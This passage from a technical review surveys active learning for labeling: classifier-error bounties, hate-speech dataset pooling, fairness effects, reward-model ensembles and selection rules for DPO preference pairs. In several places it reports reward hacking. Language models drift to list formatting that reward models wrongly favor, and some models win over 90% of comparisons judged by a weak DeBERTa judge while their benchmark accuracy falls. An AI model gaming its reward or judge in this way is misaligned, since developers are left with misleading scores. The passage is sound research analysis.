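For comparison, student interns checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's scores. Such a sample contains more errors than a plain random one because it includes more pages the classifier was unsure about. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 9% of the sampled pages and 27% of the pages that workers submitted. For adult content, it was wrong on 16% of the sampled pages and just over 25% of the submitted ones.

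Most of the errors the random check found were close to the classifier's boundary. But a quarter of the errors the workers found, or about one in 15 of their submissions, were pages the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence.

These rates don't show how hard the errors were to find. Workers saw the classifier's answer before submitting a page, so they could drop failed attempts. The paper also does not compare the cost per error.

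To check whether the workers had found only oddities, the researchers trained new models to tell missed offensive pages from false alarms. A model trained on some of the workers' errors did well on the rest, so the errors had something in common. It did poorly on errors from the random check, and vice versa, so the two methods had found different weaknesses. Some of the similarity among the workers' errors may come from the workers themselves, since someone who finds one page that earns a bonus has good reason to submit more like it.

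Attenberg and colleagues did not test whether the new examples improved the original classifiers. They warned that giving too much weight to a model's biggest mistakes can make the model worse.

### Hate speech without the usual words

Many hate-speech datasets contain only posts with words from a list. Hateful posts without those words can't be selected, however many posts people label. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) used a varied set of models to select posts instead of a word list.

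The researchers used pooling, a method from research on search engines. They started with 13.6 million randomly collected English tweets and trained five kinds of classifier on each of five earlier datasets. A tweet qualified for labeling if any of the 25 models scored it above a threshold. The researchers drew at random from the qualifying tweets because they had found that labeling only the highest-scoring ones produced less varied examples of hate.

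Crowd workers judged 14.1% of the tweets in the final dataset hateful, while fewer than 3% of tweets in general are. To measure how far the dataset went beyond the usual words, the researchers calculated

relative coverage = 100 × (hateful tweets without a listed word) / (hateful tweets with one)

The result was 14.6, compared with 10.4 for an earlier dataset that combined keyword searches with random sampling. Datasets built only from keywords score zero by definition. The new dataset contained nearly four times as many hateful tweets without listed words per label, a larger gain than the difference in scores. The comparison is rough because the two projects defined hate differently and the new dataset had fewer than 100 such tweets.

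Classifiers performed poorly on these tweets. One based on the language model BERT detected 65 of the 119 hateful tweets in the test set that contained listed words, but only four of the 15 that did not.

The coverage figure leaves out hateful tweets that every model scored below the threshold, because nobody labeled them. Using 25 models makes such gaps less likely, but all 25 learned from the same five datasets. Rahman and colleagues note that one of these datasets drew sexist posts from discussions of sports and another covered the 2020 US election, so the new dataset may be skewed toward the same topics.

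They also tested active learning, but only afterward and only on tweets already in the dataset. It found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half the labels. That would have saved money, but it could not have found any hateful tweets that pooling had missed.

### When the errors fall on one group

Active learning can help a neglected group if the model is unsure about its members. In *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell "a" from "d" in computer-generated images of red and blue letters. In one test, one of the colors was rare. In the other, each letter appeared mostly in its own color, so the model could rely on color instead of shape. The table shows results after people would have labeled a tenth of the images. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two colors, in percentage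 points.

| How the images were chosen | Gap, one color rare | Accuracy | Gap, color misleading | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 88.5% | 10.7 | 87.2% |
| Equal numbers of each color | 2.4 | 90.7% | 10.3 | 86.9% |
| By disagreement (BALD) | 2.1 | 94.1% | 3.6 | 91.7% |

Selection by disagreement narrowed both gaps without using color information. Including equal numbers of each color barely helped when color was misleading, probably because most of the red letters were still the same letter. However, the images were clean and had no labeling errors, and the researchers ran each test only three times.

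*Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues, 2026) found that selection can also favor the wrong group. The researchers trained models to outline the left caudate, a small structure deep in the brain. They used synthetic MRI scans so they could alter the shape of the caudate in one group and leave it normal in the other. They began with 10 labeled scans and added four at a time until they had 86.

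Choosing scans by average entropy added more scans from the normal group, although those from the altered group were harder to outline. This method was often the worst for both accuracy and fairness. Each scan contains about 2.2 million voxels, so the average mostly reflects uncertainty outside the caudate. When the researchers averaged entropy only around the caudate, the method chose more altered scans and the gap between the groups narrowed.

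They narrowed it further by multiplying each scan's score by a weight for its group:

weight = e^z / (sum of e^z over the groups)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the group's average Dice score falls below the overall average. If one group is half a standard deviation below that average and the other is half a standard deviation above it, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. By the end, this method reduced the gap by 75% compared with ordinary entropy when the difference in shape was large, and by 86% when it was small. But ordinary entropy was a weak baseline. Entropy around the caudate came close to the weighted version without using group labels, and random sampling was often the most accurate method, though it left a larger gap.

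### Criminal-justice records

Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017), in *Interpretable Active Learning*, examined whether a poor start has lasting effects on groups. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and trained a model to predict who would be rearrested within two years. They ran active learning from 150 different starting pools, each with 400 randomly chosen records, and added 1,500 labels one at a time. They measured how a group's uncertainty compared with everyone else's:

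uncertainty bias = 1 − (share of the group with confident predictions) / (share of everyone else with confident predictions)

A prediction counted as confident if the model's certainty was at or above the median. If the model made confident predictions for 40% of one group and 60% of everyone else, the group's uncertainty bias would be 0.33.

The model tended to end up less certain about the groups it had been less certain about at the start. It remained less certain about Black defendants than about white or Hispanic defendants, even though Black defendants were the largest group in the data. Phillips and colleagues conclude that researchers should correct imbalances in a starting set before they begin active learning.

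The starting pool explains only part of this. Within each racial group, the initial uncertainty bias accounted for 12% to 26% of the variation in the final bias. The order of the groups was much more stable, so it probably comes from something that all 150 pools shared. For example, the recorded facts may predict rearrest less well for some groups, in which case a better starting set would not close the gap.

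The study also measured the model's confidence rather than its accuracy. If the model were confident but wrong about a group, that group would have a low uncertainty bias and get few new labels.

### Reward models that share a mistake

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that disagreement within an ensemble of reward models reveals some errors but not others. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models from different random starting points and turned each into five reward models.

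The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary preference data, but they disagreed more about answers from a language model that had been trained to score highly with one of them. Averaging five models' scores therefore helped. When a single reward model picked the best of many summaries, its choice beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors.

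Other errors affected every member of the ensemble. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, even when the ensemble's members had been pretrained separately. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. In another experiment, summaries doubled in length.

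Suppose five reward models each give a list a 90% chance of beating an answer in plain prose. Their disagreement score is zero, even if people would choose the prose 70% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Training pushes the language model toward answers unlike that data, where all the reward models err in the same direction.

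*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a larger ensemble does not solve this. When reward models come from repeated runs of the same training process, adding more of them brings their average closer to the process's long-run average. As with repeated human labels, only the independent errors cancel out, so the language model still learns to produce whatever the reward models' shared bias favors.

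The same paper shows why even a small shared error can matter. If the reward models overrate a kind of answer by b points, optimal training multiplies its probability, relative to correctly scored answers, by an extra factor of

e^(b/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. With b = 1, the factor is 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 55 when λ is 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run new experiments on ensembles, so the proof does not show how much of the error in current reward models is shared.

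However, training can make such an error easier to find by chance. If the formats of the two answers are independent, a random pair has one list and one prose answer about 15% of the time when 8% of answers are lists, and half the time when 50% are. At the 50% rate, a developer who asked people to judge 200 random pairs from the updated model would get about 100 useful comparisons, while choosing pairs by disagreement could skip all of them.

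### Dividing feedback among people

People also differ in what they want from a language model, and a model may predict some people's preferences badly while being sure of its predictions. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, a paper from October 2026, studies how to divide a fixed number of human labels among people. A small language model predicts each person's preferences, and human labels replace some of those predictions. The method chooses which ones to replace by estimating the prediction's squared error:

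estimated error = m × (1 − p)² + (1 − m) × p²

Here p is the small model's probability that the person prefers the first answer, and m is the average probability from three other language models.

| Small model (p) | Other models (m) | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Ranking by entropy would put the first case at the top. This method ranks the second case higher, where the small model is confident but the others disagree with it. It still misses a confident error that all four models share, as in the third case if the person prefers the second answer.

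The method then multiplies the estimated error by two factors, one favoring people whose preferences the data currently represent poorly and the other favoring a group the developer has chosen to prioritize. The table shows how accurately the resulting training data represented people's preferences, where 100 is perfect. It averages the results for four collections of simulated people, with human labels for 20% of the comparisons. The priority group was a random tenth of the people.

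| How comparisons were chosen | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.6 | 77.5 | 81.3 |
| At random | 85.3 | 82.0 | 85.1 |
| Highest entropy | 86.5 | 82.2 | 86.1 |
| Estimated error, everyone weighted equally | 90.1 | 87.4 | 90.0 |
| Estimated error, with both priorities | 90.0 | 87.1 | 93.9 |

Selecting by entropy did better than random selection on average but barely helped the worst-served people. Selecting by estimated error improved both the average and the results for the worst-served. Giving the chosen group priority raised its score by about four points with little harm to anyone else, partly because the method also favored poorly represented people. When the method did not favor them, doubling the chosen group's weight gave a tenth of the people more than a third of the labels and left the worst-served people worse off.

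These differences mostly disappeared after training. When Ding and colleagues trained language models on the labels with DPO, changing whom the selection favored moved each measure by at most 0.13 points in the two collections where they tested this. Choosing what to label by estimated error, rather than by entropy or at random, made a larger difference of at least 0.37 points.

The preferences in these collections were synthetic, and real people may be less consistent or harder to predict. In a small test, 13 people ranked the new method's answers above those from random or entropy selection, but they were judging what would suit the simulated users, not themselves.

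### Random labels, paid searches and quotas

A project can reserve some labels for random cases, pay people to search for errors, or set quotas for groups.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random share | Part of the labeling budget | Rare errors |
| Paid search | People who can find or write examples | Errors that nobody thinks to look for |
| Quotas by group | A list of groups and a way to identify their members | Errors within a group, and groups not on the list |

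A random share is the best starting point because nobody has to guess where the model is wrong. About 300 random labels give a 95% chance of including at least one example of an error that affects 1% of cases. For the same chance, an error that affects one case in 1,000 requires about 3,000 labels, and one as rare as the missed hate speech in Attenberg and colleagues' example requires about 60,000. Even then, one example may not be enough for anyone to notice a pattern.

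Paying people to search for errors is better when the errors are rare and serious. A developer could ask people to write prompts for which a reward model confidently prefers the worse of two answers, and pay bonuses that increase with the gap between the two scores. Independent reviewers would need to decide which answer is better, since the prompt's writer has a financial interest in the result.

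Quotas make sense when a developer already knows that a group has too few labels, but equal numbers do not guarantee equal results. In Danaee and colleagues' scans with large differences in shape, a model trained on equal numbers from both groups had a Dice score of 0.88 for the altered group and 0.93 for the normal one. Training on the same total number of scans, all from the altered group, gave scores of 0.89 and 0.88 respectively. The gap almost closed, mainly because the normal group's score fell.

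Balancing groups can also make later selection less reliable. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) found that balancing skin-lesion data could make accuracy more equal between groups but worsened the model's uncertainty estimates. A project that uses quotas should therefore check each group's accuracy on randomly chosen cases instead of relying on the model's confidence.

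A developer cannot tell how common an error is from examples that people were paid to find, because nobody knows how likely each example was to be found. To estimate this, the developer can use the examples to build a filter, run it on the whole pool and have people label a random sample of the matches. If the filter finds 2,000 matching preference pairs and the reward model is wrong about 60 of the 100 that people label, the model is probably wrong about roughly 1,200 of the 2,000. The developer can then decide whether the error is common enough to justify more labels.

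## Does choosing preference pairs by uncertainty beat choosing them at random?

For language models, choosing preference pairs purely by uncertainty has rarely clearly beaten choosing them at random. Methods that also select for varied prompts or a large gap in quality have done better, although the largest gains come from an experiment where a language model supplied the labels instead of people.

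### Robots, games and summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players on people's choices between video clips lasting one or two seconds. An ensemble of reward models, usually three, predicted which clip people would prefer. The researchers then asked people to compare the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

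Christiano and colleagues tested this rule by replacing it with random choice, using labels computed from each task's true score. Gleave and Irving, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), report that the rule helped in about three-quarters of the tasks, while Christiano and colleagues say that it made performance worse in some. Label noise cannot explain the failures, because the computed labels contained no errors.

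The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When all the labels came from the start of training, one agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up endless volleys. *LEMUR* (2026) similarly reports that, in newer simulated control tasks, choosing the pairs with the highest entropy gave a modest gain over random choice, but the amount of behavior shown in each clip mattered more.

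Gleave and Irving tested this on language data, using about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They hid the labels and used each method to choose 4,096 to reveal. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one that the method ranked highest. One method favored comparisons on which the reward model was least confident, and another favored those on which the members of an ensemble disagreed most. Neither significantly beat random choice over five runs.

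They explain the first method's result by saying that people often disagree about summaries, and much more about some pairs than others. The model's overall uncertainty then mostly reflects disagreement among people, which more labels cannot remove. The ensemble was supposed to solve this, so the researchers checked whether its members disagreed more where its error was larger. They trained a model on all the human labels and used it in place of the labelers, so they knew the true probability of every label. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even the larger ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

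Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues' later results support this, since their ensembles worked better when each member was pretrained separately. But pretraining several models is expensive, and most developers start from one.

### Near-ties, near-copies and clear gaps

Even a perfect estimate of the probability that people prefer one answer would not tell a developer which pairs to label. To see why, suppose a reward model uses only one feature of an answer, such as the number of correct facts, and multiplies it by a weight w. If answer A has d more correct facts than answer B, the scores differ by wd. The formula for preference pairs given earlier, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, then predicts that a person prefers A with probability

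p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wd))

The developer wants to learn w. Let y be 1 if the person prefers A and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the probability of the observed label changes with w at the rate

(y − p) × d

If the model is right, this averages zero, and its variance gives the same formula that may explain why choosing by entropy failed in Du and colleagues' experiment:

information = p × (1 − p) × d²

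Statisticians call this the Fisher information. After n labels on such pairs, the typical error in the estimate of w is about 1/√(n × information), so quadrupling the information halves the error. The table shows the result when w is 1.

| Difference between the answers (d) | Chance that a person prefers A | Entropy (bits) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.00 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.84 | 0.20 |
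| 2.4 | 92% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Entropy ranks the near-tie first, although one label on the pair with a 92% preference is worth about 175 labels on the near-tie. At the other extreme, where the result is almost certain, a label also adds little. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare labeling such a pair to watching a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

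Real reward models use many features, so a near-tie can be very informative. Suppose answer A is 2 points better on accuracy, answer B is 2 points better on clarity, and the model gives both features the same weight. The model predicts a 50% chance that the person prefers A, but the label would show which feature the person cares about more. Added up over the two features, the information is 0.25 × (2² + 2²) = 2. Two nearly identical answers would have about the same entropy as this pair, so entropy can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

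DPO has a different reason to avoid near-ties. It does not estimate a weight for each feature but pushes the language model toward one answer and away from the other. If a share P of people prefer A and the model currently predicts p, the average push toward A is proportional to

P − p

At the start of training, the language model is identical to its frozen copy, so p is 0.5 for every pair. The average push from a label is then 0.4 when 90% of people agree on a pair and zero when they split evenly. With an even split, any single label still pushes the model, but in an arbitrary direction.

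Experiments also show that the gap between the two answers matters. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a language model can improve by learning from pairs of weak answers, as long as one is better than the other. But some gaps did not help, and the gains leveled off as the preferred answers got better. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the difference in ability between the models that wrote the answers from the difference in quality within a particular pair, which can vary enormously even among pairs from the same two models.

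### ActiveUltraFeedback

The most direct comparison of these ideas comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They worked through about 60,000 prompts in batches of 64:

1. Thirty language models, from very small to very large, each answered every prompt.
2. An ensemble of small networks predicted a score for each answer, with a lower and an upper bound.
3. A selection rule picked two of the 30 answers to each prompt.
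4. An LLM judge scored both answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The answer with the higher average became the preferred one.
5. The researchers retrained the ensemble on the labels so far.

They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each finished set of pairs, once with DPO and once as a reward model. They tested the DPO version on mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general helpfulness, and the reward model on a separate benchmark. The table shows gains over the untrained model, which averaged 0.506 on the four tests and scored 0.290 on the reward-model benchmark.

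| How the rule picked two answers | Preferred answer's score | Gap to the other answer | Gain on four tests (DPO) | Gain on reward-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.5 | 1.0 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 3.7 | 0.5 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be best | 4.9 | 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Large gap, using randomly drawn scores | 4.8 | 2.8 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
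| Large gap, using optimistic bounds | 4.7 | 2.6 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Same two models every time | 4.5 | 1.6 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The pure-uncertainty rule picked the pair for which the ensemble's range of plausible preference probabilities was widest. With DPO, this did worse than random choice. For reward models it scored 0.019 higher, but the researchers treat differences below 0.02 on that benchmark as noise. (For the four tests, the threshold is 0.008.)

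The rule unexpectedly favored answers from small, old models, because their quality was erratic and hard to predict. Its preferred answers were therefore weaker than those in the random pairs. That alone doesn't seem to explain the poor result with DPO, because the rule that looked for the two best answers had the strongest preferred answers in the table and did almost as badly. Both rules chose pairs with a small gap between the two answers.

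The rules that favored large gaps also used uncertainty. One drew a plausible score for each answer from within its bounds and picked the highest, then drew again and picked the lowest. The other picked the pair with the largest gap between the highest plausible score for one answer and the lowest plausible score for the other. Both could therefore pick an answer of unclear quality, but only if it might be very good or very bad. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either rule trained a better model than 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in pairs was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match the results of the full datasets chosen without active selection.

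Much of the gain with DPO comes from AlpacaEval 2, the test of general helpfulness, in which another language model judges the answers. On the other three tests, the average gain is 0.036 for random pairs, 0.016 for the most uncertain pairs, and 0.083 and 0.067 for the two large-gap rules. The order is the same as with all four tests, but the large-gap rules have a smaller lead over random pairs.

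The advantage for reward models is less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the two large-gap rules averaged +0.277 and +0.282 on the reward-model benchmark, about the same as the +0.278 for random pairs in the main comparison. The rules' average gains with DPO also fell, to +0.114 and +0.101, but were still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

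Pairing the same two models every time required no labels. The researchers took one answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, and treated the larger model's answer as better. This gave the best result with DPO but the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues blame a lack of variety. A reward model trained only on these pairs can probably learn to recognize the larger model's style, which is little help in judging answers from other models. The fixed pairing also lost much of its advantage when the researchers replaced DPO with two related training methods, while the large-gap rules stayed near the top. Random pairs did much better with those methods than with DPO, but only in large datasets.

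A developer starting from scratch should not expect the same reduction in labeling. The ensemble that predicted the scores used the internal features of a strong existing reward model, so part of its skill came from preference labels that others had already collected. The labels in the experiment also came from a judge that agreed with people on only 62.7% of comparisons in AlpacaEval. Human labelers might see differences between nearly tied responses that this judge missed, or they might disagree even more about which response is better.

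### When a model chooses among its own answers

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent gain from active selection in a different setting. In their experiments, the language model in training wrote all the candidate answers itself, and it wrote new ones as it learned. The selection rule had two steps:

1. Keep the prompts for which the model's answers had the highest entropy, meaning that the model could have written many different things.
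2. Among the answers to those prompts, pick the pairs with the largest gap in the scores that DPO implies.

They trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. Several reward models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 supplied the labels in turn. They measured how often each trained model's answers beat its starting model's, and whether its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks had fallen. Active selection did not reliably beat random choice on either measure, and each cycle of selection and training took 20.2 times as long.

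This result is little evidence about choosing pairs by uncertainty alone, because the second step picks pairs with large score gaps, not near-ties. It is also a weak test of choosing large gaps. Before the first update, the scores that DPO implies are all zero, so there are no gaps to choose by. Even later, answers from one model are likely to differ less in quality than answers from 30 models.

Active selection did prevent some serious failures. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to be harmless, some runs with random pairs badly damaged its other abilities. The table shows the average change in benchmark accuracy, in percentage points, with the standard deviation between runs.

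| Source of the labels | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |

The large standard deviations mean that random choice worked in some runs and failed badly in others. The difference was far smaller for two of the other models. With labels from GPT-5-mini, active selection preserved more of every model's accuracy in the harmlessness tests, but random choice won more comparisons.

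Those wins are hard to interpret because the source of the training labels usually judged the final answers too. When DeBERTa filled both roles, some models won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. They had apparently learned to produce answers that a weak judge rated highly.

The extra time also matters less if people supply the labels. In these experiments a program labeled each pair, so selection took up most of the cycle. If a person spends five minutes on each comparison, a slow selection step that saves even a modest share of the labels may be worthwhile, but Oh and colleagues found no such saving.

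Papers that test "active preference learning" sometimes mean different things by it. In 2024, Muldrew and colleagues proposed a rule that uses the model's certainty about which answer is better. Oh and colleagues and Shen and colleagues interpret this rule as picking the pairs with the largest predicted difference, while *CoAct* (2026) describes it as picking the pairs on which the model is least certain. These interpretations are opposites, so anyone comparing published results needs to check the formula rather than rely on the name.

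### Methods that have saved labels

The best evidence for active selection with human labels comes from *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024). Its method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on comparisons of Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on comparisons of news summaries. Human labelers typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time on such tasks.

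Melo and colleagues argue that earlier attempts failed because they selected redundant pairs. If the model is unsure about one summary of a post, it is probably unsure about similar summaries too, and a single batch may include all of them when one label would have been enough. Their score therefore has two parts:

score = ensemble disagreement + β × novelty of the prompt

The constant β sets the balance. A prompt is more novel when it lies far from other prompts and few similar prompts have labels. The program updates novelty after each pick, so choosing one prompt makes its neighbors less likely to be picked. Disagreement stays fixed until the next retraining.

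The Reddit labels came from the same collection in which Gleave and Irving had found no benefit, so the data alone cannot explain the different results. Melo and colleagues selected for variety as well as disagreement, and they trained an ensemble of small add-on networks on top of a frozen language model instead of retraining the whole model for each member. They also measured how much probability the model gave to people's actual choices, which rewards a model for being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Gleave and Irving measured only how often the model predicted the right choice. It is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement. Variety depends only on the prompts, so a developer could select for it before collecting any labels.

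Shen and colleagues reach variety by another route, through the information formula. With several features, the information from a batch is a matrix, and they choose the batch that makes its determinant as large as possible. Suppose one pair carries 1 unit of information about how much people value accuracy, and another carries 1 unit about clarity. Two pairs of the first kind give

(2 × 0) − 0 = 0

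because the batch reveals nothing about clarity. One pair of each kind gives

(1 × 1) − 0 = 1

The rule therefore avoids both near-copies and batches that teach the model the same thing repeatedly. The researchers compared eight selection methods on two datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and this method and a similar one performed best and most consistently. Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts made labeling even more efficient, although people may find it strange to judge whether a good poem is better than a good recipe.

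Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, defend near-ties, but not all of them. They want a reward model to put every pair in the right order. It should then stop asking about a pair once the order is clear, even if the size of the gap is not. Their score is

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − size of the estimated gap

The table shows three invented pairs.

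| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty | Which rule picks it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Widest margin of error |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Zhao and Jun's rule |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 + 0.10 = 0.05 | Uncertainty sampling |

Uncertainty sampling picks pair Z because it has the smallest estimated gap, although a few more labels would settle which response is better. Picking the pair with the widest margin of error wastes labels on pair X, where the better response is already clear.

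In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can save many labels. Suppose there are 15 unrelated kinds of comparison, 14 with a true gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, choosing by the widest margin of error takes about 15/0.1² = 1,500 labels to get every order right, while Zhao and Jun's rule takes about 15 + 1/0.1² = 115.

They tested the rule on existing human judgments of chatbot answers, adding 50 labels at a time and averaging over 50 runs. Reward models trained on the pairs it selected predicted people's choices better than those trained on pairs selected at random or by four other methods. Pure uncertainty sampling lagged at first but had nearly caught up by the end, while the determinant method started well and then improved slowly. The rule's reward models were also better at picking the best of eight answers to new prompts, as judged by two larger reward models,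 although some of the differences could be due to chance.

Pure uncertainty sampling did far worse in a simulation with 100 pairs. Forty were near-ties, whose two answers differed only slightly and in much the same way from pair to pair. The method used most of its labels on these and learned little about the other pairs, as the information formula would predict.

Ranking every pair correctly is difficult and not always useful. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, it matters little which one the reward model ranks higher. Zhao and Jun leave open how their gains would affect a language model trained with the reward model.

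### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what they looked for, where the answers came from and how they measured success.

| Study | Source of labels | Source of answers | What the rule looked for | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | True task score | Agent in training | Disagreement | Mixed |
| Gleave and Irving | People | Existing summaries | Low confidence or disagreement | No clear gain |
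| Melo and colleagues | People | Existing summaries | Disagreement and varied prompts | 33% to 68% fewer labels |
| Zhao and Jun | People | Existing chatbot answers | Pairs whose order is unclear | Better reward model |
| Melikidze and colleagues | LLM judge | 30 models | Uncertainty | Worse with DPO, unclear for reward models |
| Melikidze and colleagues | LLM judge | 30 models | Large gaps | Much better with DPO, unclear for reward models |
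| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and LLM judges | Model in training | High-entropy prompts, then large gaps | No consistent gain |

A reward model has to score many kinds of answers, including close ones, so it benefits from variety and can learn from some near-ties. DPO uses the pairs to push the language model toward the preferred answers, so it benefits from clear gaps. This explains how the same fixed pairing could produce the best DPO model and the worst reward model.

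The right rule also depends on the decision. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) considers how to find the best of a few options for each kind of prompt. It proposes comparing each pair of options in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that one option beats the other. An evenly matched pair therefore gets about 2.8 times as many comparisons as a pair in which one option wins 90% of the time. This makes sense when the project can compare the same options repeatedly, because a close contest needs more votes to decide. It makes less sense when people will see each answer only once.

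A selection rule can find pairs with a large gap in quality only if the pool contains them. Thirty models of very different ability produce many such pairs, while one model's answers to the same prompt may be nearly equal in quality. A developer who trains a model on its own answers therefore has less to gain from selection, and random pairs are a reasonable default. For DPO with a mixed pool, choosing pairs with large gaps is probably better.

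Another advantage of large-gap rules over uncertainty sampling is that they send people pairs the reward model is confident about. If the model wrongly favors lists, the rule may pair a high-scoring list with low-scoring plain prose, and a person can then reverse the order. An LLM judge that also favors lists would confirm the mistake. OpenAI found confident errors in a similar way for PRM800K, but it had an answer key to identify the wrong solutions.

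But pairs with a large gap become less useful as models improve. A language model that already avoids bad answers needs to learn the difference between good and very good ones, which these pairs rarely show.

### What a test with human labelers would need

None of these studies asked people to label newly selected pairs from a mixed pool and then compared both the reward models and the language models trained on them. Such a test would need to compare at least five ways of choosing pairs from the same prompts and pool of answers: at random, by entropy, by ensemble disagreement, by large predicted gap, and by information and variety together. Repeating the test with a second pool, written by the language model in training, would show whether the results depend on having answers of very different quality.

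*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) suggests another control for experiments on disagreement. Answers on which reward models disagree may also have unusually low scores, so a gain could come from training on difficult prompts rather than from the disagreement itself. The paper's design includes two comparison groups, one with the same initial scores but not selected for disagreement, and a random one of the same size. The pilot results cover only the random group.

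The labeling would be expensive but feasible. Gleave and Irving assume that each comparison takes five minutes. At that rate, labeling 5,000 pairs for each of the five methods would take about 2,080 hours, or one person's full-time work for a year, and the second pool would double that. A smaller test could drop some methods, but it should keep random choice and repeat the training several times, because runs with different random seeds can vary by more than the effect being measured.

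The developer should also time the judgments, as with experts who label scans. If people take three times as long to judge a near-tie as a clear pair, the near-tie is worth choosing only if it improves the model at least three times as much.

Finally, people should compare the models on new, randomly chosen prompts, without knowing which method produced which model. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% takes at least 400 judgments, and distinguishing 52.5% from 50% takes at least 1,600.
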